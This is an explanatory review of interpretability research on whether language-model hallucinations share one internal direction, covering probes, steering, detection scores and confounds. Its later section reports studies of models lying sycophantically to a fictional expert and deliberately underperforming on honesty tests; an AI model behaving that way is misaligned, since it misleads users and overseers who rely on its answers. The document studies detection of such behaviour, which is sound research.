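# Do hallucinations in language models come from one internal direction or from several distinct failures?

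## What exactly is being asked?

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. They answer questions and summarise documents fluently, but some of what they write is false or made up, which researchers call hallucination. Most researchers who study it look only at the output. A smaller group looks inside the network while it runs to find out whether hallucination has one identifiable basis there.

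*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of wrong answers. A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston completes a sentence about her city of birth with "Portland". The same model completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. Both answers are confident, grammatical and wrong, but they may have little in common inside the network. The model has no stored information about Johnston to draw on, whereas it has a great deal about Obama, including a strong link to Chicago that produces the wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues call this second kind of error an associated hallucination.

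The question is whether the same fault caused both errors. If so, one detector could flag both, and one adjustment to the network might prevent both. If not, "hallucination" is a label for outputs that look alike but have different faults behind them, and each fault needs its own detector and repair.

### What counts as a hallucination

Some definitions of hallucination are broader than others. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it as a confident answer that isn't true. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes content that contradicts itself or has no reliable basis. A definition that covers the research on internal mechanisms is fluent model output that is false, or that the supplied source does not support, presented as if it were sound.

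That definition joins two standards. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world. A contextual hallucination is a statement that a document given to the model does not support, whether or not the statement is true. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives an example that fails both, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. A statement can also fail only one standard, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks. If the summary correctly names the vaccine's manufacturer but the article never mentions it, that is a contextual hallucination even though it is true. A summary that copies a wrong year from the article contains a factual hallucination but not a contextual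 one.

An error about Obama's birthplace presumably involves what the model stored during training, while an error about an article involves how it handles the text it was given, so there is no obvious reason why both should leave the same trace inside the network. Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of a whole test set-up (the input, the output, the evidence available and the unit being judged) rather than of the model alone. A detector trained on one benchmark's labels inherits that benchmark's definition of hallucination, so two teams who each report a "hallucination direction" may have looked for different things.

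Better models still hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, with 68% of its answers correct. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or abstained. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong answers in such cases, at 4%. The benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use.

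### What training explains, and what it leaves open

The best-known explanation of hallucination is statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text. They compare writing valid statements with an easier task, telling valid statements from plausible errors. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

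error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are usually small; a birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates for one right one. Now, some facts follow no pattern. Learning a thousand birthdays is no help with the next. For facts like these the model's error rate should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in training, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing: the number of things seen only once is a guide to how many remain unseen.) The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors at all.

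Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know", but on this account the way developers grade models discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which makes answering worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses three points. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got over three quarters wrong, yet was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which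 abstained more and made many fewer errors. The trade-off persists in newer systems, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

A single cause in training doesn't imply a single mechanism inside the network. The proof treats a model only as a probability distribution over texts, and Kalai and colleagues note that it doesn't rely on any property of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The same bound would apply to two networks with identical output probabilities and completely different internals. Pressure to guess explains why a model guesses, but not how the network produces the guess. The network might fall back on a common city, follow a strong association, or misread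 a document.

The statistical account also covers more than one cause. It includes falsehoods that models copy from their training text and errors from a poor fit between model and task, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" (there is one; in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three). But several causes could still produce the same internal state, perhaps a general level of uncertainty that precedes every wrong answer. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. An internal signal could in principle catch errors of that kind. Only measurements inside the network can settle whether it would also catch "Chicago".

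### Reading and changing the inside of a network

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta that Cheang and colleagues use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, made of many small units called neurons, transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the numbers already in the list. The running total, which every layer reads from, is the residual stream. The list at one layer and one token is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

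Cheang and colleagues, following earlier research by Geva and colleagues, describe three steps by which a model appears to process a factual sentence. Early layers build up many attributes at the tokens of the name "Barack Obama". Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the sentence, and the upper layers extract the attribute that the sentence calls for, here a city. An error could arise at any of these steps.

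An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector w in that space. How far an activation extends along the direction is the dot product:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆.

With three numbers instead of 4,096, h = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Because this w has length 1, the score is also the signed length of the projection of h onto w. Much of the research assumes that some meaningful properties correspond to directions, so that a high score indicates the property.

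The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. A researcher collects activations from many answers, labels each answer as hallucinated or sound, and fits w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the hallucinated ones. The researcher then has to test the probe on answers that weren't used to fit it, because a probe with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred examples can nearly always separate the examples it was trained on, even if the labels are random. A sparse autoencoder can find candidate directions without labels. It learns many directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

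The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one. If two hallucinations score 5 and 2, and two sound answers score 3 and 1, the hallucination scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score sound answers higher than hallucinations. AUROC doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, which may need resetting for each new kind of data.

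All of this is reading, and reading establishes only a correlation. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, but warming the thermometer does not heat the room. To test for causes, researchers intervene while the model runs:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, h′ = h + αw, or subtracts it with a negative α, and the researcher checks whether the output changes. A variant removes the component along a direction of length 1 altogether: h′ = h − (w·h)w.
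- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run. If a run that would have ended in "Chicago" ends in "Honolulu" after the swap, the swapped activation contained something that made the difference.

Unlike steering, patching does not need a candidate direction, and it is better suited to finding where in the network, and at which token, a difference arises.

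### Three hypotheses and four tests

In these terms, three answers to the opening question are possible.

1. One shared direction. At some layer there is a single vector w such that hallucinated answers score higher on w·h than sound ones, whatever the kind of hallucination. One vector and one threshold would make a general detector.
2. A small shared subspace. No single vector is enough, but a few vectors v₁, …, vₘ are, and the best direction for each kind k of hallucination is a weighted sum of them: wₖ = aₖ₁v₁ + … + aₖₘvₘ. The kinds differ in the mixture and share the ingredients.
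3. Several mechanisms with separate signatures. The best direction for one kind has little to do with the best direction for another, or the signals sit at different layers or tokens. Some kinds may leave no readable signal.

The subspace hypothesis is informative only if the subspace's dimension, m, is clearly smaller than the number of kinds of hallucination, or if vectors fitted on some kinds also work on a kind left out of the fitting. Otherwise it is trivially true, because the vectors for ten kinds of hallucination, for example, always lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions.

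The angle between two directions is also weak evidence for or against any of the three. Researchers often report the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, so a cosine of 0.2 is small but still far above chance. And two probes with quite different weights can separate the same data equally well. The answer therefore has to depend mostly on four tests of what a direction does.

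If a probe can read the signal, it should reach an AUROC well above 0.5 on new answers. The main risk is a confound. If the hallucinated examples mostly concern obscure people and the sound ones mostly concern famous people, a probe for fame will score very well. A successful probe is also little help in choosing between the three hypotheses, since all of them allow a good probe for a single kind of error.

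Does the signal transfer from one kind of hallucination to another? The hypotheses predict different answers. If there is one shared direction, a probe trained on invented birthplaces should keep its AUROC on unfaithful summaries. If the mechanisms are separate, the AUROC should fall towards 0.5. If there is a shared subspace, the AUROC should fall part of the way, and a probe trained on several kinds of hallucination should still work on a new one. Transfer between two sets of trivia questions is weak evidence, because the kind of error may be the same in both. If a probe fails to transfer, another probe needs to be trained directly on the second kind of hallucination to show that there was a signal to find.

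A single pooled score can hide the answer to this question. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on errors like "Portland" and 0.5 on errors like "Chicago", and the test set has nine "Portland" errors for every "Chicago" error. Its overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so it looks like a good general detector even though it does no better than chance on errors like "Chicago".

If a direction helps cause hallucinations, subtracting it from the model's activations should make them rarer and adding it should make them more common. A fair experiment compares these effects with those of a random direction of the same length, since any large enough change to a network's activations disturbs its output. A direction can pass the reading and transfer tests and still fail this one, because a signal can track hallucinations without causing them.

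The last test is whether the effect is specific to hallucination. A direction might track something broader, such as the rarity of a name or a general readiness to decline questions, and still do well on the other three tests. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is also useless, so a steering experiment has to count the correct answers that steering removes as well as the hallucinations.

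## How do researchers look for a hallucination direction, and what have they found?

Azaria and Mitchell showed in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that a classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was false. The same year, Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to find directions related to truth. Li and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), changed a model's activations along such directions during generation to make its answers more truthful. Azaria and Mitchell's method was still competitive in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX* (2026), which compared 22 detection methods. On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, level with the new probe proposed in *PARALLAX*. However, a crude comparison of the answers' wording, with no access to the model, reached 0.77 on the same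 set.

### The search, step by step

Researchers start with answers the model wrote itself. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, answer questions about short passages. They stored its activations at all 32 layers for 15,000 answers. The questions come from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so any specific answer to one of those is a hallucination by definition.

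Researchers then label each answer as hallucinated or not. Salehmohamed and colleagues checked automatically whether an answer contained a reference answer or came close to one in meaning. They also had a second language model judge whether the passage supported the answer, and trained their probes on those judgments. Language models make mistakes when judging answers. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026), labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched human labels for 87.9% of 1,000 answers. If the other labels, about one in eight, are wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to make errors. People also disagree with each other. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), three people marked the hallucinated words in each output. Their agreement beyond chance on whether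 an output contained any hallucination was between 0.39 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

Next the researcher picks a token and a layer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) lists the usual choices of token as the last one of the input, the last one of the output, or an average over either. A probe that works on the last input token predicts an error before the model has written anything. The activation at the last output token also reflects the answer's own words, and the probe may be detecting those words. The best layer varies between models. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found it at layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B, with neighbouring layers nearly as good. Trying every layer on the test answers and reporting the best one overstates the score, so researchers have to choose the layer using the training answers alone.

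The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract one average from another:

w = (mean activation of hallucinated answers) − (mean activation of supported answers).

With two numbers per activation, means of (3, 2) and (1, 1) give w = (2, 1). This ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose that the first number has a variance of 100, the second a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The difference of 2 in the first number is then small compared with the noise, yet w gives that number twice the weight. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (0.02, 1), which puts fifty times as much weight on the second number. Logistic regression makes a similar correction by another route. It sets

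P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

The difference of means and logistic regression each produce a single vector, but the two vectors differ. Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three models and three datasets. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network, which can combine activations in non-linear ways, changed the score by at most 0.002. For judgements about single tokens, however, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes do better than linear ones, so a single direction may not be enough in every case.

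Finally, the researcher scores answers that weren't used to fit the probe. The penalty matters here because a probe with many weights can fit its training answers much better than new ones. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fitted probes to 15,090 answers. Without any limit on the weights, the AUROC was still between 0.087 and 0.202 higher on the training answers than on new ones. Restricting the probe to the 512 directions along which the activations vary most cut the gap to about 0.01. Researchers can also shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure to check that the score falls to chance. Lee and colleagues got 0.500, which is chance level, so their pipeline wasn't producing high scores from meaningless labels.

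### What else could a probe be detecting?

A probe can pass the held-out test and still have little to do with hallucination. This problem is most serious when the model did not write the text being tested. Many benchmarks supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, and researchers feed both to the model and compare the activations. The labels then mark errors in someone else's text rather than the model's own. On HaluEval, a widely used benchmark of this type, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 from the wording alone. Their own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers.

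Lee and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same check on their own result. With supplied answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.943. When they applied the difference-of-means direction from the supplied answers to 817 answers the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction fitted to the generated answers had a cosine of −0.095 with the direction from the supplied answers. The pilot is small and covers one model, but it means the 0.952 above describes how models process right and wrong text written by others.

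Other groups found the same weakness using different data. CH-Wang and colleagues created artificial hallucinations, in some tasks by changing the source document so that a correct response no longer matched it. Probes trained on these transferred poorly to hallucinations that LLaMA-2-13B had produced on its own. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes are worse at detecting a model's hallucinations when the probes' training data are not specific to that model.

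A hallucination probe may also be picking up style, and length is the easiest aspect of style to measure. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test data, response length predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.712 in question answering, but only 0.515 in summaries. Lee and colleagues also checked length, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.610 in their data. Other features of the text can matter too. Ricco and colleagues sampled 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of ten models and converted the text of each answer into numbers with a separate sentence encoder. After labelling 30 to 50 answers to a prompt, they could classify the rest with a score above 90% without using any activations from the model that wrote them. A hallucination probe therefore needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the text, even if every answer in the test set responds to the same question.

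Mixing topics or tasks can also inflate a detector's score. If one task produces more hallucinations than another, a detector can score higher on the mixture by distinguishing between the tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues ran MiniCheck, an existing tool that checks whether a document supports a statement, on a mixture of question answering, summaries and descriptions of data. Its AUROC was 0.663 on the mixture but between 0.490 and 0.605 within each task.

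The fame of the subjects is harder to control for, because obscurity makes errors more likely. One remedy is to sample the model repeatedly on the same question and compare its right and wrong answers, so that the subject is equally famous in both groups. Ricco and colleagues' data have this form. But such a dataset contains only questions that the model sometimes gets right, so it leaves out errors like "Portland", where the model had nothing to recall. Matching the subjects for popularity avoids that problem, but it requires a good measure of how familiar each subject is to the model.

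### The case for a single direction

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, make the strongest claim for one direction. They study contextual hallucinations using a separate observer model, which reads a source passage followed by a continuation and generates nothing. A linear probe is applied to the observer's residual stream at the full stop of the last sentence. Because the method doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the text, it works for text from any model, including those available only through a company's servers.

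For the news data, they took articles and summaries from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum collections and had GPT-4.1 write two replacements for a sentence in each summary, one containing only facts from the article and one containing an invented detail. They also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories with endings that either fit or contradict the opening. In one story, a man who has been bald for ten years goes to the barber. He buys scalp oil in the ending that fits and gets a haircut in the one that contradicts the opening.

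O'Neill and colleagues report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated) with recall R (the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, as the observer, F1 reached 0.98 on CNN/DailyMail by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. On ContraTales, the same model reached 0.70 (another comparison in the paper gives 0.75), and the larger Gemma-2-27B reached 0.84. If half the endings are contradictory, as the paired design suggests, flagging every ending would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Against that baseline, 0.70 is a modest result and 0.84 is a clear improvement.

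These scores come from probes fitted separately to each dataset, so they show that the observer's activations separate sound from unsound text in both the news data and the stories, but not that the same vector does so in both. O'Neill and colleagues moved a probe between the two news collections with little loss, but GPT-4.1 had invented the details in both. They also traced which parts of Gemma-2-9B contribute to the score of a probe at layer 10. In both the news data and the stories, the feed-forward parts of layers 7 and 8 raised the score and that of layer 9 lowered it. This suggests that the same layers contribute to that score in both kinds of text, though the score could still be much less accurate on stories. The researchers state that they have not established that the direction is unique.

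O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial sentences are a weak point. GPT-4.1 wrote both versions from different prompts, and only the prompt for accurate sentences also asked for a concise one. A probe could therefore pick up traces of the prompt. The story endings are deliberately similar in structure and tone, so the lower scores on the stories may be more realistic.

Two further experiments hint that the low end of the direction is linked to repetition. O'Neill and colleagues ran the Gemma-2-9B probe over a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The highest-scoring passages had no obvious pattern, but the lowest-scoring ones repeated themselves, often word for word. They also steered Gemma-2-2B with a direction from its own layer 10, adding it once as the model began to summarise an article. At a strength of +60, GPT-4.1 judged 86% of summaries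 to contain hallucinations, and fewer than 5% were repetitive. At −60, the hallucination rate was 35%, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive.

So the direction affects what the model writes, but its effect isn't specific to hallucination. Both experiments fit a simpler reading, in which one end of the direction represents repeating existing text and the other represents adding something new. A model that only repeats existing text has few opportunities to make things up. O'Neill and colleagues also report no comparison with a random direction of the same length, so the size of the intervention may account for part of the effect.

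Rathmayr and colleagues provide better evidence that observers can detect real errors. They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses from six language models in which people marked the unsupported passages. Their probe averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the response. On 2,700 new responses, it reached an AUROC of 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. The AUROC was lowest on summaries, between 0.770 and 0.838. One vector per observer could therefore detect naturally occurring contextual hallucinations from several models and in three tasks, although its training data included all three tasks.

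Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested activation probes on RAGTruth, but theirs scored about 0.47, no better than chance. They trained on 400 responses and tested on 100, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the lack of training data is the most likely explanation, so the failure is poor evidence that there was no signal to find.

### When the model is told to invent

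Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with a written description of a character trait, such as a propensity to make up facts, rather than a collection of mistakes. An automated pipeline then writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference in activations between responses that display the trait and responses that don't. This calculation resembles the difference of means above, applied to different examples. Anthropic extracted a hallucination vector this way from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with vectors for traits such as flattery.

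Steering with the hallucination vector made the models invent information. When Anthropic instead varied how strongly a system prompt encouraged invention, the activation along the vector before the response began predicted how much the model would invent. Training on flawed data, including one set of wrong solutions to maths problems, made the models hallucinate more in general. Subtracting the vector afterwards reversed this change but somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

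It is less clear whether this vector is related to ordinary errors. A model told to make things up may have the right answer available and write something else, but an ordinary question about Obama's birthplace contains no such instruction. The vector could represent following a certain kind of instruction, or a habit of supplying confident detail, and steering with it would still produce falsehoods.

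Some evidence suggests a wider link. Anthropic used its vectors to rank real conversations by how much training on them would strengthen each trait, then trained models on the highest-ranked ones. These models hallucinated more than models trained on a random selection, even after a filter had removed conversations that openly displayed the trait. In many of the conversations that promoted hallucination, the model had answered a vague request by filling in missing details without being told to. This ties the vector more closely to everyday invention, but filling a gap in a vague request is still different from recalling the wrong city. A direct test would measure the vector's AUROC on right and wrong answers to ordinary questions under a neutral prompt. The drop from 0.943 to 0.477 that Lee and colleagues found is a good reason not to assume the result.

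### Invented names in long answers

An answer of several paragraphs can contain dozens of claims, so a single label for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead labels individual entities, such as names, dates, places and citations. Because an entity occupies particular tokens, a probe can score each token as the model writes it and flag a possible hallucination mid-sentence.

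To get labels, the researchers asked five open models for long, detailed answers about topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

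The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at each token, close to the last layer. Each training label covers a whole phrase, but the error may be in a single token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues therefore begin by training on every token and gradually shift to the highest-scoring token in each phrase. The probe then has to give a high score to only one token in a hallucinated phrase, but a low score to every token in a correct one.

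On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. A version of the probe trained with LoRA, which adds a few trainable weights to each layer, reached 0.90. The linear score is the relevant one for whether the original network contains a hallucination direction, because LoRA changes the activations that the probe reads.

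The results depend on the training data. Probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on trivia questions as probes trained on trivia, scoring less than 0.05 lower. Probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. The linear probe also scored 0.86 on whether answers to maths problems were correct, although its training data had no such labels. This suggests that the probe detects something broader than invented names, perhaps a general sign that an answer is going badly.

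The probes may partly be detecting how unfamiliar an entity is. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if the web search was inconclusive, which presumably happens more often with obscure entities. Their LoRA probes also transfer well between models, with a detector built on one model usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from another. They take this as a sign that the probes capture features of factuality that the models share. But rarely mentioned names are unfamiliar to most models, so a familiarity detector would transfer too. The detectors also do worse on text from larger models, perhaps because larger models state correct facts that smaller ones have never learned. The maths result is the best evidence that familiarity isn't the full explanation, since wrong solutions don't usually contain obscure names.

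The method can miss false statements about real names, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", because they contain no invented entity. The labels sometimes cover a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as a limitation, along with reasoning errors and contradictions of a supplied document. A detector could therefore score well on invented entities and still detect associated hallucinations poorly.

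### What a good score is worth

A high AUROC on a model's own new answers, with confounds controlled, shows that the activations contain usable information about hallucination. The model's output may not reveal this information. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observer models directly whether any part of a response was unsupported, and the answers had AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. Probes on the same four models scored at least 0.166 higher.

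The information may still be too weak to use. The best probes of Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of the hallucinated entities in long answers when set to wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 entities are hallucinated, the probe flags 70 of them and 90 of the other 900, so more than half of its flags are wrong. When Obeso and colleagues had models abstain whenever the probe flagged an entity, a meaningful drop in hallucinations came with the loss of about half of the correct answers.

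A good score also doesn't show that the direction is the only one. Lee and colleagues removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, and detection fell to 0.499. The same drop would occur with any label, because removing that direction makes the average hallucinated activation identical to the average sound one, and logistic regression's best-fitting weights are then all zero. The drop therefore isn't evidence that hallucination has one basis, although Lee and colleagues take it as proof that the direction is necessary. They also reached an AUROC of 0.840 using only 100 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 4,000 in one layer, which suggests that the signal is spread widely through the network.

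Finding one direction with an observer probe also doesn't show that hallucinations share a mechanism. The observer receives only finished text, so one direction in it can respond to errors that had different causes in the model that wrote the text. For example, one model may add a false detail to a summary because it misread the article, and another because of a strong association from training. If the two sentences are identical, the observer's activations and the probe's score will be identical too.

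## Does one direction cover every kind of hallucination?

One way to test whether a single direction tracks every kind of hallucination is to train a probe on one kind and try it on the others. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with true and false statements, where probes transfer well between some kinds of statement and badly between others. A shared direction can exist even if every probe trained on a single kind misses it, so the failures don't rule one out, though some researchers have taken them as evidence against it.

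### A shared direction that a probe misses

An imaginary network has three numbers per activation and processes statements from two domains, A and B. Within each domain, each number varies around its average with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. In domain A, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones is (2, 3, 0). In domain B, the difference is (2, −2, 3).

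Score the activations along a direction of length 1, and let d be the average score of true statements minus the average score of false ones. For a random true statement and a random false one, the difference between the scores has an average of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

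A difference-of-means probe trained on domain A points along (2, 3, 0), which has a length of √13, or about 3.61. In domain A,

d = (2×2 + 3×3 + 0×0)/3.61 = 3.61, so AUROC = Φ(2.55) = 0.99.

In domain B,

d = (2×2 + 3×(−2) + 0×3)/3.61 = −0.55, so AUROC = Φ(−0.39) = 0.35.

The probe from domain A does worse than guessing in domain B, even though the direction (1, 0, 0) gives d = 2 and an AUROC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92 in both domains. The probe underweights this direction because the second number separates true from false even better in domain A, but that number's relationship to truth is reversed in domain B.

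Training on equal amounts of data from both domains solves the problem. The pooled difference of means is then the average of the two shifts, (2, 0.5, 1.5), which works well everywhere.

| Direction | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A: (2, 3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Trained on B: (2, −2, 3) | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Shared component: (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Trained on both: (2, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

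### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that earlier researchers drew the wrong conclusion from failures like this. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one. Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three groups of data:

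- Five types of truth: empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), definitional, logical, fictional (facts about Frodo, for example) and ethical. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 true and false claims for each type except the ethical one, which comes from an existing collection. The researchers presented each of these claims as the model's reply to a request for a fact.
- Two types of lying. In the sycophantic set, the model first answers a science question with no other context. It then gets the same question from a fictional expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who names a preferred answer. If the model abandons its original answer for the expert's, that counts as a lie. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie.
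- Three older honesty tests, covering insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance, in which the model writes its own deceptive responses.

The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the response. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that transferred best among the five types of truth, so the transfer scores among those five are probably a little too high.

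Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes also transferred well among the five types of truth (0.99 from definitional to empirical claims, for example) and to some of the older honesty tests. But the probes trained on types of truth scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the types of truth. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so it had apparently learned something about ordinary truth, but with the labels swapped.

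A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on every set as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that a general direction exists and that training on one domain had failed to find it.

Joint training can also succeed when the kinds of error share no direction. Suppose ten kinds of error each shift the activation by 6 units, in ten perpendicular directions, with noise of variance 1 as before. A probe trained on any one kind has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other nine. But the average of the ten directions gives d = 6/√10 = 1.90, and so an AUROC of 0.91, on every kind. This average direction has an AUROC of only 0.5 on an eleventh kind whose shift is perpendicular to the other ten. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues likewise suggest that the general directions may be mixtures of specific ones.

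This can't explain the good transfer among the five types of truth, since each of those probes had seen only one type, so those types do share something. It is still unclear whether sycophantic lying shares it too, because a probe covered sycophantic lying along with the others only when it had sycophantic examples to train on. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on many types and test it on one they had left out. Detectors built from individual neurons need the same test, including the H-neurons, a tiny set whose activity reportedly predicts hallucination. Ying and colleagues cite an encouraging 2024 result of this sort by Junteng Liu and three co-authors. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on other data, whereas a probe trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably to other tasks. Ying and colleagues still warn that new types of deception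 may escape a broadly trained detector.

### When are two directions really alike?

In 2025, Azizian and colleagues reported that truth directions from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which looks like strong evidence for separate mechanisms. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure of how similar two probes are, because it gives every dimension equal importance. Nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100 directions of an 8,192-dimensional space, so even large differences between two probes' weights in the remaining dimensions can have little effect on their scores.

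They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If all the numbers vary equally and independently, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

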